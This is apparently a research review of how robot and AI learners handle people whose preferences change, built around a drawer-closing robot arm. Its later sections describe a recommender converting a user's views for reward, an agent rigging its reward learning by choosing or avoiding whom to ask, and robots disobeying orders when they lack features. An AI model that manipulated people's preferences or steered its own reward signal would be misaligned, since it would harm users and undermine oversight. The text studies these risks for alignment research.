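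Unlike recency weighting, this design doesn't have to relearn an old preference when it returns. It would suit an owner who wants speed on weekday mornings and quiet in the evenings. But the designer must fix the number of modes in advance, and in Bıyık's model each switch depends on what the person has just seen. Neither assumption fits well when an owner moves her kitchen table and permanently prefers the left as a result.

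### Revising a written memory

An explicit memory stores preferences as notes that the learner can read and rewrite. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a language model keeps such notes for each user in a system called PAHF. It may ask a question before acting if the request is ambiguous, and the user can correct it afterwards. Suppose the memory contains the note "favourite drink: Coke", the agent brings a Coke, and the user replies that she now likes Sprite most. The update has four steps:

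1. A language model checks whether the reply contains a preference worth storing. It would discard a mere "thank you".
2. It condenses the reply into a short note, such as "favourite drink: Sprite".
3. The program finds the existing note that is closest in meaning.
4. If the two are similar enough, the language model merges them into one note, which replaces the old one. Otherwise the program adds the new note separately.

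For the drawer, "push from the left" could replace "push from the right" without affecting the note about gentleness. The fourth step is risky because a comment like "push from the left when the table is in the way" closely resembles the old note but is an exception to it, not a replacement. Whether the old preference survives depends on how the language model words the merged note.

The researchers tested the system on household and office tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The household tasks were meant for a robot but existed only as text, so the agent named an object or a place instead of moving an arm. Language models played the users, and a fixed rule judged the purchases. After a first round of learning and a test, the researchers updated the preferences in each user's profile, let the agent learn again, and tested it again. The agent received no feedback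 during the tests. The table gives success rates.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections afterwards only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

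In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory after the user's preferences changed. Its notes left no ambiguity about what the user wanted, so it had stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, the same agent did far better than the one with no memory, so outdated notes aren't always worse than none. Corrections were more reliable than questions in both sets of tasks, but they required the user to notice and explain each mistake, which the simulated users always did.

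### When nobody mentions the change

People often mention what has happened to them without saying how it affects their preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can infer the effect. A program generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. When a life event changed a user's preferences, the conversation mentioned the event but not the new preference. For example, a user who liked to discuss questions in the Socratic style became a chief executive and from then on preferred direct advice. Later conversations sometimes revealed the new preference.

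The benchmark has 4,245 questions, each asking which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies usually matched the old preference. The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. If models chose evenly among the wrong replies, a quarter of their errors would be the outdated one, but all 25 chose it more often than that, 23 of them significantly more often.

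Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage was not their main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. A robot arm controlled by a language model could have the same problem. If its owner mentions that she has moved the kitchen table to the right of the drawer, the arm might remember this and still push from the right.

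Li and colleagues scripted all these changes but based their frequency on surveys of real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants answered seven surveys. Before a planned new experience, they listed and rated six preferences it might affect, such as those about food, daily routine or risk, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

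A life event is therefore a weak reason to expect a change in preference. If the new table raised the starting probability of a change from 5 to 15 per cent, one contradicting answer from the owner would then raise it to 61 per cent, instead of 32. Without that answer, the arm would usually be right to keep the old preference. Likewise, in some benchmark questions, a model that knew only about the event had little reason to give up what the user had said earlier. Choosing the old reply is a clear failure only if later conversations had revealed the new preference.

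### When only one preference changes

The human data also suggest that a learner shouldn't forget everything when some preferences change. Even among six preferences that people had chosen because an event might affect them, some often stayed the same. The count of two to five excludes events that changed all six, so it doesn't show how rare a complete change is. But preferences unrelated to the event probably change even less. For example, an owner who has moved her table may want the arm to push from the other side, but she still wants the drawer closed.

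Deleting all of a person's earlier answers can leave her with as many new ones to give as keeping them all. Suppose she has taught the program ten preferences with nine answers each, and reverses only the one about which side she prefers, which is now the left. If the program keeps all her answers at equal weight, she needs ten new ones to put the left ahead. If it deletes all 90, she also needs at least ten, one for each preference, and nine of those repeat what she has already taught. If it deletes only the answers about the side, one new answer puts the left ahead, though two or three would be safer because some answers are wrong.

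Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a method for this kind of selective forgetting. It was designed for systems that choose one of several options for a user and see a rating only for that option. A small neural network predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, and a matrix U records how uncertain the predictions are for different features. Each rating normally reduces the uncertainty about the features of the chosen option, and standard methods never let it grow again. PEARL raises it again where a prediction was surprisingly wrong:

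U ← U + η · (rating − prediction)² · g gᵀ.

The list g holds the option's features, and η sets how strongly the program reacts.

Suppose the arm's features are the side and gentleness, and the uncertainty about each has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The arm pushes from the right, with a predicted rating of 0.9, and the owner gives it 0.1. If side is the only feature involved and η is 1, the update runs as follows:

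1. The ordinary step lowers the uncertainty about the side from 0.1 to 0.09, because the program has one more rating.
2. The program compares its error, 0.8, with its recent average error for this owner, say 0.1. The new error is larger, so the program adds 0.8², or 0.64, and the uncertainty about the side rises to 0.73. It can never exceed the original 1.
3. The average error becomes 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.59.

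The uncertainty about gentleness stays at 0.1. When the program chooses its next movement, it adds a bonus to each option's predicted rating, proportional to the average error times the square root of the uncertainty. The bonus for trying something new about the side is now 16 times as large as before. The bonus for gentleness also grows, about sixfold, because the average error multiplies both. The method is therefore less selective at first than it would be if only the matrix had changed.

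None of these steps changes the prediction. The program still predicts that the owner will like the right side until it retrains the network on recent ratings. Immediately after an unexpected rating, it tries alternatives, whereas a filter would discard the rating. This makes a wrong click less harmful, because the next few ratings can correct it. But the extra step runs in about 40 per cent of interactions, far too often for each one to mean that someone has changed their mind.

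The main test used ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models, and the researchers introduced the preference changes. With a moderate amount of change, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a learner that always chose the option with the highest predicted rating, and 2.5 points higher than the best comparable method that only becomes more certain. Models that stopped learning after their initial training scored 0.480, worse than choosing at random, which scored 0.537. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL did about as well as the learner that always chose the highest predicted rating.

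PEARL also scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. These margins suggest that uniform forgetting was at best slightly better than always choosing the highest prediction, and sometimes clearly worse. That fits the calculation for the drawer, although the test used conversations and the preference changes were artificial.

Selective forgetting is harder with robot movements because each one combines many features. If the owner gives a low rating to a gentle closing from the right, the update raises the uncertainty about that combination, but the rating doesn't show which part she disliked. Trying alternatives on a real arm also risks movements that she dislikes or that knock something over. Asking her to compare two clips that differ only in the side the arm closes from would avoid both problems.

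### What should the arm forget?

To ignore only the old answers about the side, the arm's program needs the date of each stored comparison and a record of how the two clips differed. It could then calculate separate probabilities that the person's preference has changed about the side, gentleness and whether the drawer should be closed. After one unexpected choice of the left, it would keep using the old answers and show the person another pair that differs only in the side, preferably on another day. Once the probability was high enough, it would ignore the old answers about the side and leave the rest at full weight. If the preference for the right is stored in a separate low-rank correction, the program can replace that correction without changing the reward for closing the drawer.

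The program should set the old answers aside rather than delete them. If the owner moves the table back and returns to the right, the program can restore those answers instead of starting again, as a learner with modes would. Estimating how probable it is that a preference has changed cannot settle whether the new preference should override the old one.

A learner should treat preferences with a common cause as partly dependent. In the conversations that Li and colleagues generated, one event could change several related preferences at once. If the owner reversed her choice of side because of the table, she may also want the arm to approach along a different path or slow down near the table's edge. Once the reversal is confirmed, the learner should therefore raise its starting probability that those preferences have changed too, so that a single contradicting answer about the path counts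 for more than before.

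## Do requests in words make clear what has changed?

When a user chooses between two clips of her robot arm, the program needs further answers to find out which difference between them mattered to her. If she types "from the left instead", that one request is enough to identify the feature and the direction, and "instead" shows that she is replacing an earlier preference.

A typed request is also less likely than a click to be a slip. When one click in ten is wrong, a single unexpected choice of the left raises the probability from 5 to only 32 per cent that her preference has changed. If only one typed request in a hundred were wrong, an unexpected request for the left would raise it to 84 per cent.

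But words can leave a lot open:

| Request | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "More gently" | a feature and a direction | how much more gently |
| "From the left instead" | a feature and its new value | whether this holds only while the table is in the way |
| "Leave it open" | an outcome | whether this holds today or from now on |
| "Be careful with the glass" | an object | whether to slow down or keep further away |
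| "Not like that" | that something was wrong | what was wrong and what would be better |

"Not like that" gives the program little more information than a thumbs-down. "Leave it open" could be a lasting change to the task, or the owner may just be putting away cutlery and want the drawer closed in five minutes. If the arm treats her request as permanent, the drawer stays open all week, but if it treats the request as a single exception, it may close the drawer the next morning when she wanted it open for good.

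### From a phrase to a reward

To learn from "more gently", a program has to link the phrase to a difference in movement. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks to do this, using pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. If the arm moves faster in the second, the phrase might be "move faster", whether or not anyone would want the faster movement.

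One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. For trajectories A and B, training minimises

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The loss is small when the phrase points in the same direction as the change from A to B. In two simulated tasks with robot arms, the phrase did so for 83 and 85 per cent of the examples kept out of training. A program that accurate would misread about 16 per cent of the owner's requests, far more than one in a hundred, and her request for the left would then raise the probability of a changed preference to only 22 per cent.

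Once the networks agree, the program can use a phrase to train a reward model. Suppose the lists hold just two numbers, for gentleness and speed. The owner watches a closing with the values (0.2, 0.5) and asks for it "more gently", which the program represents as (1, 0). It adds the two lists to get (1.2, 0.5), an imaginary trajectory that nobody has recorded, and derives two kinds of comparisons:

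- The imaginary trajectory is better than the one she watched.
- It is also better than what other requests would have produced, such as (0.2, 1.5) for "faster", because she could have asked for that and didn't.

Both go into the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In simulation, using both kinds worked better than using either alone.

Interpreting a request by comparing it with requests the person didn't make can produce contradictions over several rounds, because people tend to ask for whatever the robot currently lacks most. If the reward is a weighted sum, "more gently" implies that gentleness has a larger weight than speed. Once the arm is gentle but slow, the person asks for "faster", which implies the opposite. No weights satisfy both requests, even though the person hasn't changed their mind. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, which can avoid the contradiction by adding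 less reward for each further increase in gentleness.

"Slower" followed by "faster" is ambiguous for a similar reason. The owner may have changed her mind, or the arm may have slowed down too much after the first request. Each time, she is asking for a change from the movement she has just watched, without specifying how large the change should be. The program should therefore store that movement with her request, just as it should store what she was comparing against when she gave a thumbs-up.

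### Phrases against plain comparisons

Yang and colleagues also had ten people teach a real robot arm to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. With one method, participants typed a phrase about a single movement in each of 20 rounds, and with the other, they chose between two movements. After every five rounds, they rated the movement that the reward model scored highest.

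These ratings were significantly higher over the session with phrases than with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, people scored the phrase method 23.9 per cent higher on average. Phrases also took 11.3 per cent less time per question, even though people had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten users called phrases time-efficient, while one said so of comparisons. More users were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons (eight) than with that of phrases (six).

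Participants had instructions to aim for the spoon and avoid the pan, and only the speed was up to them. The arm was also limited to 32 recorded movements, and the comparison method used randomly chosen pairs. A system that chose its pairs well might have come closer.

When people used phrases, the average rating fell between the fifth and the tenth round. The researchers suggest that this was chance, or that people were more lenient after watching only five movements. The second explanation would fit the idea that people expect more as the robot learns, but ten people are too few to tell.

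The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), added a way to choose the most informative movement to show next. This method converged faster in simulation, but in a study with ten people the improvement in ratings was not statistically significant.

Both papers also test a simpler use of phrases, without a reward model. The program picks the recorded movement whose difference from the current one best matches the latest phrase. This improved the simulated arms' movements, but the arms could loop between good movements without reaching the best one, because each step ignored all earlier requests. If the drawer's owner reversed a request, such a program would follow the reversal immediately. But when she asks for "more gently", it could also undo her earlier request, "from the right",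 if the gentlest closing on record comes from the left.

The simulated users kept the same preferences throughout, so these experiments don't show how the reward model handles a reversal. It learns from the whole history of phrases, so old requests for the right would presumably counteract new requests for the left, just as old comparisons counteract new ones. The method also assumes that each phrase concerns one feature. Hirota and colleagues leave vague requests such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work.

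### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a short computer program and revise it after every round. For the drawer, the code might add 1 point for reaching the handle, up to 2 for pushing the drawer inwards, and 10 once it is shut. If the person then says "more gently", the model could add a penalty for a hard impact, but if they say "leave it open", the model would have to replace the goal.

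Named terms make this reward easier to correct than a reward network. The model can rewrite the line that sets the side from which the arm pushes without changing the others, so nobody has to give enough new answers to outweigh nine old ones.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, describe a system called CARD that revises reward code in this way, though without any human feedback. GPT-4 writes the code. Another program trains a policy on it and reports the success rate, the value of each term during training, and details of the best and worst attempts. One of their examples is a simulated arm that has to unlock a door:

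1. In the first revision, GPT-4 added a reward for rotation, changed the weights of the other terms and removed a reward for orientation that the code had never implemented. The arm did no better.
2. In the second revision, it added a large reward for completing the task and refined the reward for gripping, with a bonus for closing the gripper. It also removed the rotation reward, which hadn't helped. The success rate then rose significantly.

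The goal throughout was to unlock the door, so these revisions are like responses to improvement feedback. A third revision helped on the door, but performance fell considerably on two other tasks, pressing a handle and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 made unwanted changes to a reward that already worked.

Changing the term for a goal may not be enough to replace it, because other terms may still reward the old goal. Suppose the model changes the last term of the drawer code to give 10 points whenever the drawer is not completely shut, but keeps the other two terms. Leaving the drawer alone then earns 10 points, but reaching the handle and pushing the drawer almost shut earns nearly 13, so the arm will learn to push it almost shut.

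CARD's safeguard against bad revisions would also cause problems here. Each time GPT-4 revises the code, the system checks the new version against stored attempts before training a policy on it. Successful attempts should earn more reward per step than failed ones, and if too few do, the system skips training and has GPT-4 revise the code again. After the request "leave it open", all the stored successes still end with a closed drawer, so correct code for the new goal would fail the check until someone relabelled the attempts.

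### What helps when a model revises the code?

Many systems of this kind exist, and their designers often test them under different conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that runs them in a common framework. The researchers tried out 30 design choices on nine simulated tasks and found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
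- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging each reward function by how often the robot succeeds at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the history.

Simply including the dialogue history gave no clear benefit, nor did the other 25 choices, among them several of the researchers' own ideas.

The revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The researchers used the EPIC distance to measure how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the task. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the average distance for four methods began at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 and rose by up to 0.06 over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task. So the code can produce better policies without getting closer to the intended reward. That may be good enough while the task stays the same, but adjusting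 weights can't turn a reward for closing a drawer into one for leaving it open if the code has no term for the new goal.

Two of the researchers also rated how natural the resulting movements looked. One simulated robot earned a good score for scratching a patient's itch, but it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The task descriptions given to the language model usually specify the outcome but little about how the robot should achieve it. An owner who adds "more gently" supplies that missing detail.

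Neither CARD nor BIRD tests contradictory human feedback. CARD has no human in the loop, and the two raters in the BIRD study judged finished movements without asking for changes. Both studies kept the task description fixed.

### When the first reward was wrong

Feedback can also contradict a reward function that never matched what the person wanted. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) start from such a function and let a user correct it. In one example, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for reaching its goal, but it loses 1 for every step forward and none for turning, so it learns to turn on the spot forever.

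Their method, ITERS, repeats the following steps:

1. It trains the agent for a while and shows the user the attempts that score best under the current reward.
2. The user marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour and may add an explanation. This can name a feature, name an action or state a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. The program makes many similar examples by keeping what the explanation mentions and randomising the rest.
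4. A neural network learns to predict in how many rounds the user has marked behaviour like this. Its prediction becomes a penalty on top of the original reward.

The explanation lets a single mark count for many situations. If the owner marks a closing and names the impact as the reason, the program generates closings with the same impact but different speeds, heights and sides, and learns to penalise them all. Without the explanation, the program would have to guess which of these features had bothered her.

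The penalty grows each time the user marks the same behaviour, so repeated feedback can overcome a large error in the original reward. Suppose a formula gives slamming the drawer 3 points more than closing it quietly, because slamming is faster, and the user's mark adds a 1-point penalty to slamming each round. After three rounds the two behaviours have the same score, and after the fourth, closing the drawer quietly scores higher.

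Because the penalty grows with each round of marking, an old complaint is hard to withdraw. If the owner has marked closings from the left in four rounds and then comes to prefer them, she cannot lower the penalty. She can only mark closings from the right, and if the formula treats both sides equally, she would need five rounds to put the left ahead. ITERS is built on the assumption that the formula is wrong and the user is right, and it cannot represent a user whose feedback was right both times because her preference changed.

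Gajcin and colleagues report that ITERS corrected the reward in the grid, a simulated motorway and a task of ordering warehouse stock. The users were programs that always objected to the same behaviour, such as four turns in a row. None of the environments involved a robot either, so the evidence for robots and real owners is indirect.

### Comments that go too far

*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used comments from real people to guide a robot's gestures. GPT-4.1 wrote code for Pepper, a humanoid robot, to move its arms, head and body while speaking 50 everyday phrases. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos of the robot. They rated from 1 to 5 how expressive, relevant and fluid the gestures were, and could add comments.

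The feedback reached the language model in two ways. The first was few-shot prompting, in which the model sees earlier examples but its weights don't change. A separate step condensed the comments on each gesture into a short description, which went into the model's instructions with the gesture's average ratings and code. The second way was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's weights to make it more likely to write the better-rated of two gestures.

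By the fifth round, ratings had improved significantly on all three measures and for every type of phrase, but the gains were moderate. For example, the relevance of gestures that went with encouragement rose from 2.00 to 2.78, and the largest gain in expressiveness was 0.32. Ratings rose most in the second round, then partly fell back before stabilising.

To separate the effects of the two methods, the researchers tested the original model with the history and the trained model without it. The history brought the largest overall gains. DPO mainly made gestures more relevant and fluid when the model also had the history. Without the history, the trained model used the same four or five gestures for everything.

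The robot's behavior also changed more than people had asked for. After some viewers objected to how the robot used its arms, it largely stopped moving them in the second round. In the third, it often just nodded. A comment on a particular arm movement doesn't make clear whether the viewer wants less of that movement, a smoother version, or no arm movements at all. Similarly, if the drawer's owner complained about a push from the left, the arm could then avoid the left side in every task.

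The study can't show how a robot should follow one person's changing wishes, because every round had new participants. Averaging their ratings and condensing their comments also hides disagreements among them, as pooling their comparisons would.

### How an old rule survives

A robot can follow taught requirements without retraining if it keeps them in its context, the text and other data that its model receives before the robot acts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *In-Context Learning for Robots*. They note that a retained correction can help in later attempts if its conditions remain valid, and they list "retaining teaching while revising obsolete experience" among directions for future research.

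A list of rules is the simplest form of such a memory. In work from April 2026 with the humanoid robot ARMAR-7, a language model edits a rule list after feedback. The new rule replaces the old one instead of having to outweigh it, but the outdated preference can remain elsewhere.

Suppose the arm's list contains these rules:

1. Close the drawer after use.
2. Push the drawer from the right.
3. Approach the kitchen unit along its right-hand side.

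The owner moves her table and says "push from the left instead". The model rewrites the second rule but leaves the third, which doesn't mention the drawer. It added that rule weeks earlier to make pushing from the right easier. So the arm still approaches on the right, where the table now stands, and has to reach across to push from the left.

The model may also add the new request as a separate rule because its wording differs from the old one. "Push the drawer from the right" and "when tidying up, close drawers from the left" can both stay on the list, and the phrasing of the next instruction then determines which one the arm follows. PAHF's memory reduces this risk by merging notes with similar meanings.

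Examples can preserve a preference that is no longer in the rules. In the gesture study, the history made the model more likely to reuse movements from earlier rounds. If the arm's context still contains an example of successfully closing from the right, the model may copy it despite the new rule.

Finally, editing the text doesn't change the network's weights. Huang and colleagues point out that where a robot stores information about a task determines how long the information persists and how it can be reset. If the owner's earlier feedback was also used for fine-tuning, as in the gesture study, the preference for the right remains in the weights even after the text no longer contains any rule about it.

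To find such remnants, the program needs a record of where each rule came from. It could store every rule with the owner's original request, the date and any condition, such as the position of the table. When she reverses a request, the program can retrieve all the rules and examples that depend on it. If it is unclear whether she is replacing a rule or making an exception, the program could ask her. It can also test the edited list by having the arm plan a closing in simulation and checking which side the arm approaches and pushes from.

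## Should the latest feedback always win, and when should the robot ask?

If the owner of a robot arm asks it for weeks to push a drawer from the right and then tells it to push from the left, the simplest rule is to follow the new instruction. She has watched the arm for longer by then, so she knows more about what it can do. It is also her arm and her kitchen, so the decision is hers, and the arm shouldn't overrule her because of what she wanted last month.

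But her latest feedback can be a poor guide to what she wants. She may have confused the two sides, or she may be in a hurry and accept a slam that she would normally object to. The arm's behavior may also have changed her mind, for example if it pushed so clumsily from the right that she gave up on that side.

Obeying a request and learning from it are separate decisions. The arm can push from the left today and leave its reward model unchanged until it has more evidence. Her authority is mainly a reason to do what she asks, while the doubts are mainly about whether to learn from it.

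### Obeying orders or working out what they imply

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that infers what the person wants from all her orders so far and does that. In the paper's model, the person knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(value / β), where the value is the reward the ordered action would bring her and β measures how erratic she is. If β is close to 0, she almost always gives the best order.

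They define the robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra reward it earns compared with carrying out the order, which is zero for an obedient robot. They prove that the best inferring robot never does worse than an obedient one on average, and that the two behave identically only if the person never gives a poor order.

Suppose the owner always wants the same side but names the other one in one order out of five. An arm that obeys each order uses the side she wants 80 per cent of the time. After nine orders, an arm that follows the majority has a 98 per cent chance of using it. But this gain depends on her wishes staying the same, as the model assumes. If she changed her mind, the arm would keep following her old orders until the new ones outnumbered them, as happens with pooled comparisons.

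The proof also assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have and could earn less reward than an obedient robot. For example, an arm that cannot represent a glass next to the drawer would treat a detour around the glass as a mistake to correct. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still reached the largest possible advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

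They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were all it knew. Suppose three closings have speed and gentleness values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle one the best, because any weights that put it above the first also put the third above it. If the owner orders the middle closing, either she has a reason that the arm cannot represent or she has made a mistake. A robot that finds many such orders continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

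The test relies on a robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most probable. Misjudging β, the parameter for how careless the person is, doesn't change which action this robot picks, because the error scales all its estimated weights by the same factor.

No people took part in these simulations. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. By that advice, the robot should push the drawer from the left when she asks, since a push from the wrong side does little harm.

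### Which version of the person should judge?

Even a robot that understood its owner perfectly would have to choose which of her preferences to serve if they changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this choice with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states and actions, plus a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the robot's actions can change θ as well as the physical world.

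To calculate a total reward over H steps, a designer must decide which reward function judges each action:

- initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t)
- current preferences: Σ R_θₜ(s_t, a_t)
- final preferences: Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t).

In their main example, a recommendation system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Over three steps, the totals are:

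| Whose preferences judge | Leave Bob alone every time | Show him the theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

Judging by current preferences rewards the system for converting Bob, because the first step scores −100 but the next two score 100 each. Over only two steps, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20. Judging by final preferences rewards conversion even over a single step, because every step is scored by the preferences Bob has after he is converted.

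Maximising Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a believer, it would reward the system for keeping him one, even after he lost interest on his own. It can also reward changing someone's mind. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would dislike being one as soon as he became one. A system that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

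A robot can have this kind of influence without persuading anyone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which people come to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who enjoys only carrying onions gets 3 points of enjoyment per soup, while someone who enjoys only carrying plates gets 1. A robot judged by the person's current or final preferences could therefore gain by blocking the plates until the person takes up onions. A robot judged by initial preferences could gain by keeping someone who likes carrying plates away from the onions, in case she started to like carrying those too.

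Common training methods implicitly choose which of a person's changing preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues compare TAMER, which learns from ratings given as the robot acts, to judging behaviour by the person's current preferences. They compare RLHF to judging by final preferences, because people judge the behaviour after it ends. Always following the latest feedback has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, since it can reward a robot for changing the person's preferences to favour what it did.

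They examine eight rules and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but in many situations it also rules out every plan except doing nothing.

The numbers alone cannot show which influence is acceptable. In a second story with the same structure, a tired woman called Diana doesn't want a digital trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has more energy she welcomes the nudges. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. Similarly, two owners might both switch from the right to the left, one because she moved a table and the other because the arm kept hitting the cupboard on the right. To tell them apart, the program would need a record of what the arm had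 been doing before each change.

### When a robot can steer what it learns

A robot that plans ahead while it is still learning its reward may choose actions for their effect on what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, demonstrate this with a simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares. The agent can fetch money, worth 10 points if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it should be a doctor. It loses 0.1 points with every move. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and until then it gives each career a weight of one half.

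The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared this agent with one whose reward always matched what the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

| What the parents would say | What the first agent learned to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
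| Both "doctor" | ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent could predict the mother's answer but still made the detour, because only an answer it actually heard could determine its reward. In the second case, it avoided both parents because their answer would have committed it to the less rewarding career.

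Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour affects which reward it learns on average. The first two cases are riggable. In the third, both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the agent cannot change the average. It still chooses the more convenient parent and does badly when they disagree. To prevent this too, the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning the reward depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change.

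A household arm could do much the same. If the owner's partner tolerates slamming, the arm could ask him instead, or wait to ask until the owner is in a hurry. Systems that fit a reward model and then train the policy on it separately have less opportunity to do this, because the policy does not plan its own future reward. The risk would be greater for an arm that planned over several rounds of feedback.

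The second agent shows the researchers' remedy, which is to base the reward on what the person would have said under a fixed procedure. But they admit that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and an owner who can change her mind in the fourth round can do that. Designers can still limit rigging by deciding in advance who answers and what triggers a question, instead of letting the policy determine this.

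### People who are still finding out what they want

Later feedback can deserve more weight even if a new owner's preference never changes, because she may not know at first which movement suits her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation with slot machines whose payouts are unknown. In each round, a person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to use, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only her suggestions.

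Suppose the drawer closes smoothly in 80 per cent of pushes from the left and 60 per cent from the right. The owner sees one push from each side and names the better one, guessing if they were equally good. She will name the right-hand side 40 per cent of the time. After 20 pushes from each side, she will do so only about 8 per cent of the time. A program inferring which side suits her should therefore give her later choice about six times as much weight on the log-odds scale. This weighting follows from the idea that she is still learning, but Chan and colleagues did not test such a rule.

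One experiment tested a robot that ignored the fact that the person was still learning. Simulated people used five strategies to choose among four machines over 50 rounds. The robot had trained to help someone who already knew the best machine but sometimes chose the wrong one by mistake. With four of the five strategies, the person earned less with this robot than with no help. For example, someone who usually chose the machine with the best record so far, and tried a random one in a tenth of rounds, earned 3.95 points less than with no help. With a robot that had trained with that strategy, she earned 2.13 points more than with no help.

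The exception was a strategy that other researchers use to model human behaviour. Under that strategy, the mistaken robot gained 1.28 points. So the simulations show that ignoring a person's learning can do harm, but not how often it would harm real people.

The harm can build up because the robot's choices limit what the person learns. If the first few pushes from the right happen to go well, the owner asks for more of them. An arm that always follows her most frequent request then never pushes from the left, and neither learns that the left is better. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck like this.

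In another version, the robot could either choose a machine itself or let the person choose. After training with people who were still learning, the robot first tried all the machines so that the person could compare them. It then watched what she chose and used the machine it estimated was best. A new arm could also show its owner several closings from both sides before treating her choice as settled.

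### When is a question worth asking?

The arm can ask what a surprising request means instead of guessing. Many systems choose their questions using an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same answers but start from different weights. The program looks for pairs of clips for which the models make different predictions.

Disagreement between models is different from uncertainty within each model. If all five models in an ensemble give the left side a 50 per cent chance, they all predict that the owner has no preference, and her answer would add little. If two give it 95 per cent and three give it 5 per cent, her answer helps to show which are wrong. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by model disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and people often can't tell the selected clips apart.

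An ensemble is also bad at detecting that someone has changed her mind. Once all the models agree on the right side, the program stops asking about it, just as the PAHF agent did once its notes seemed clear. The arm therefore also needs to ask when feedback contradicts a prediction on which all the models agree.

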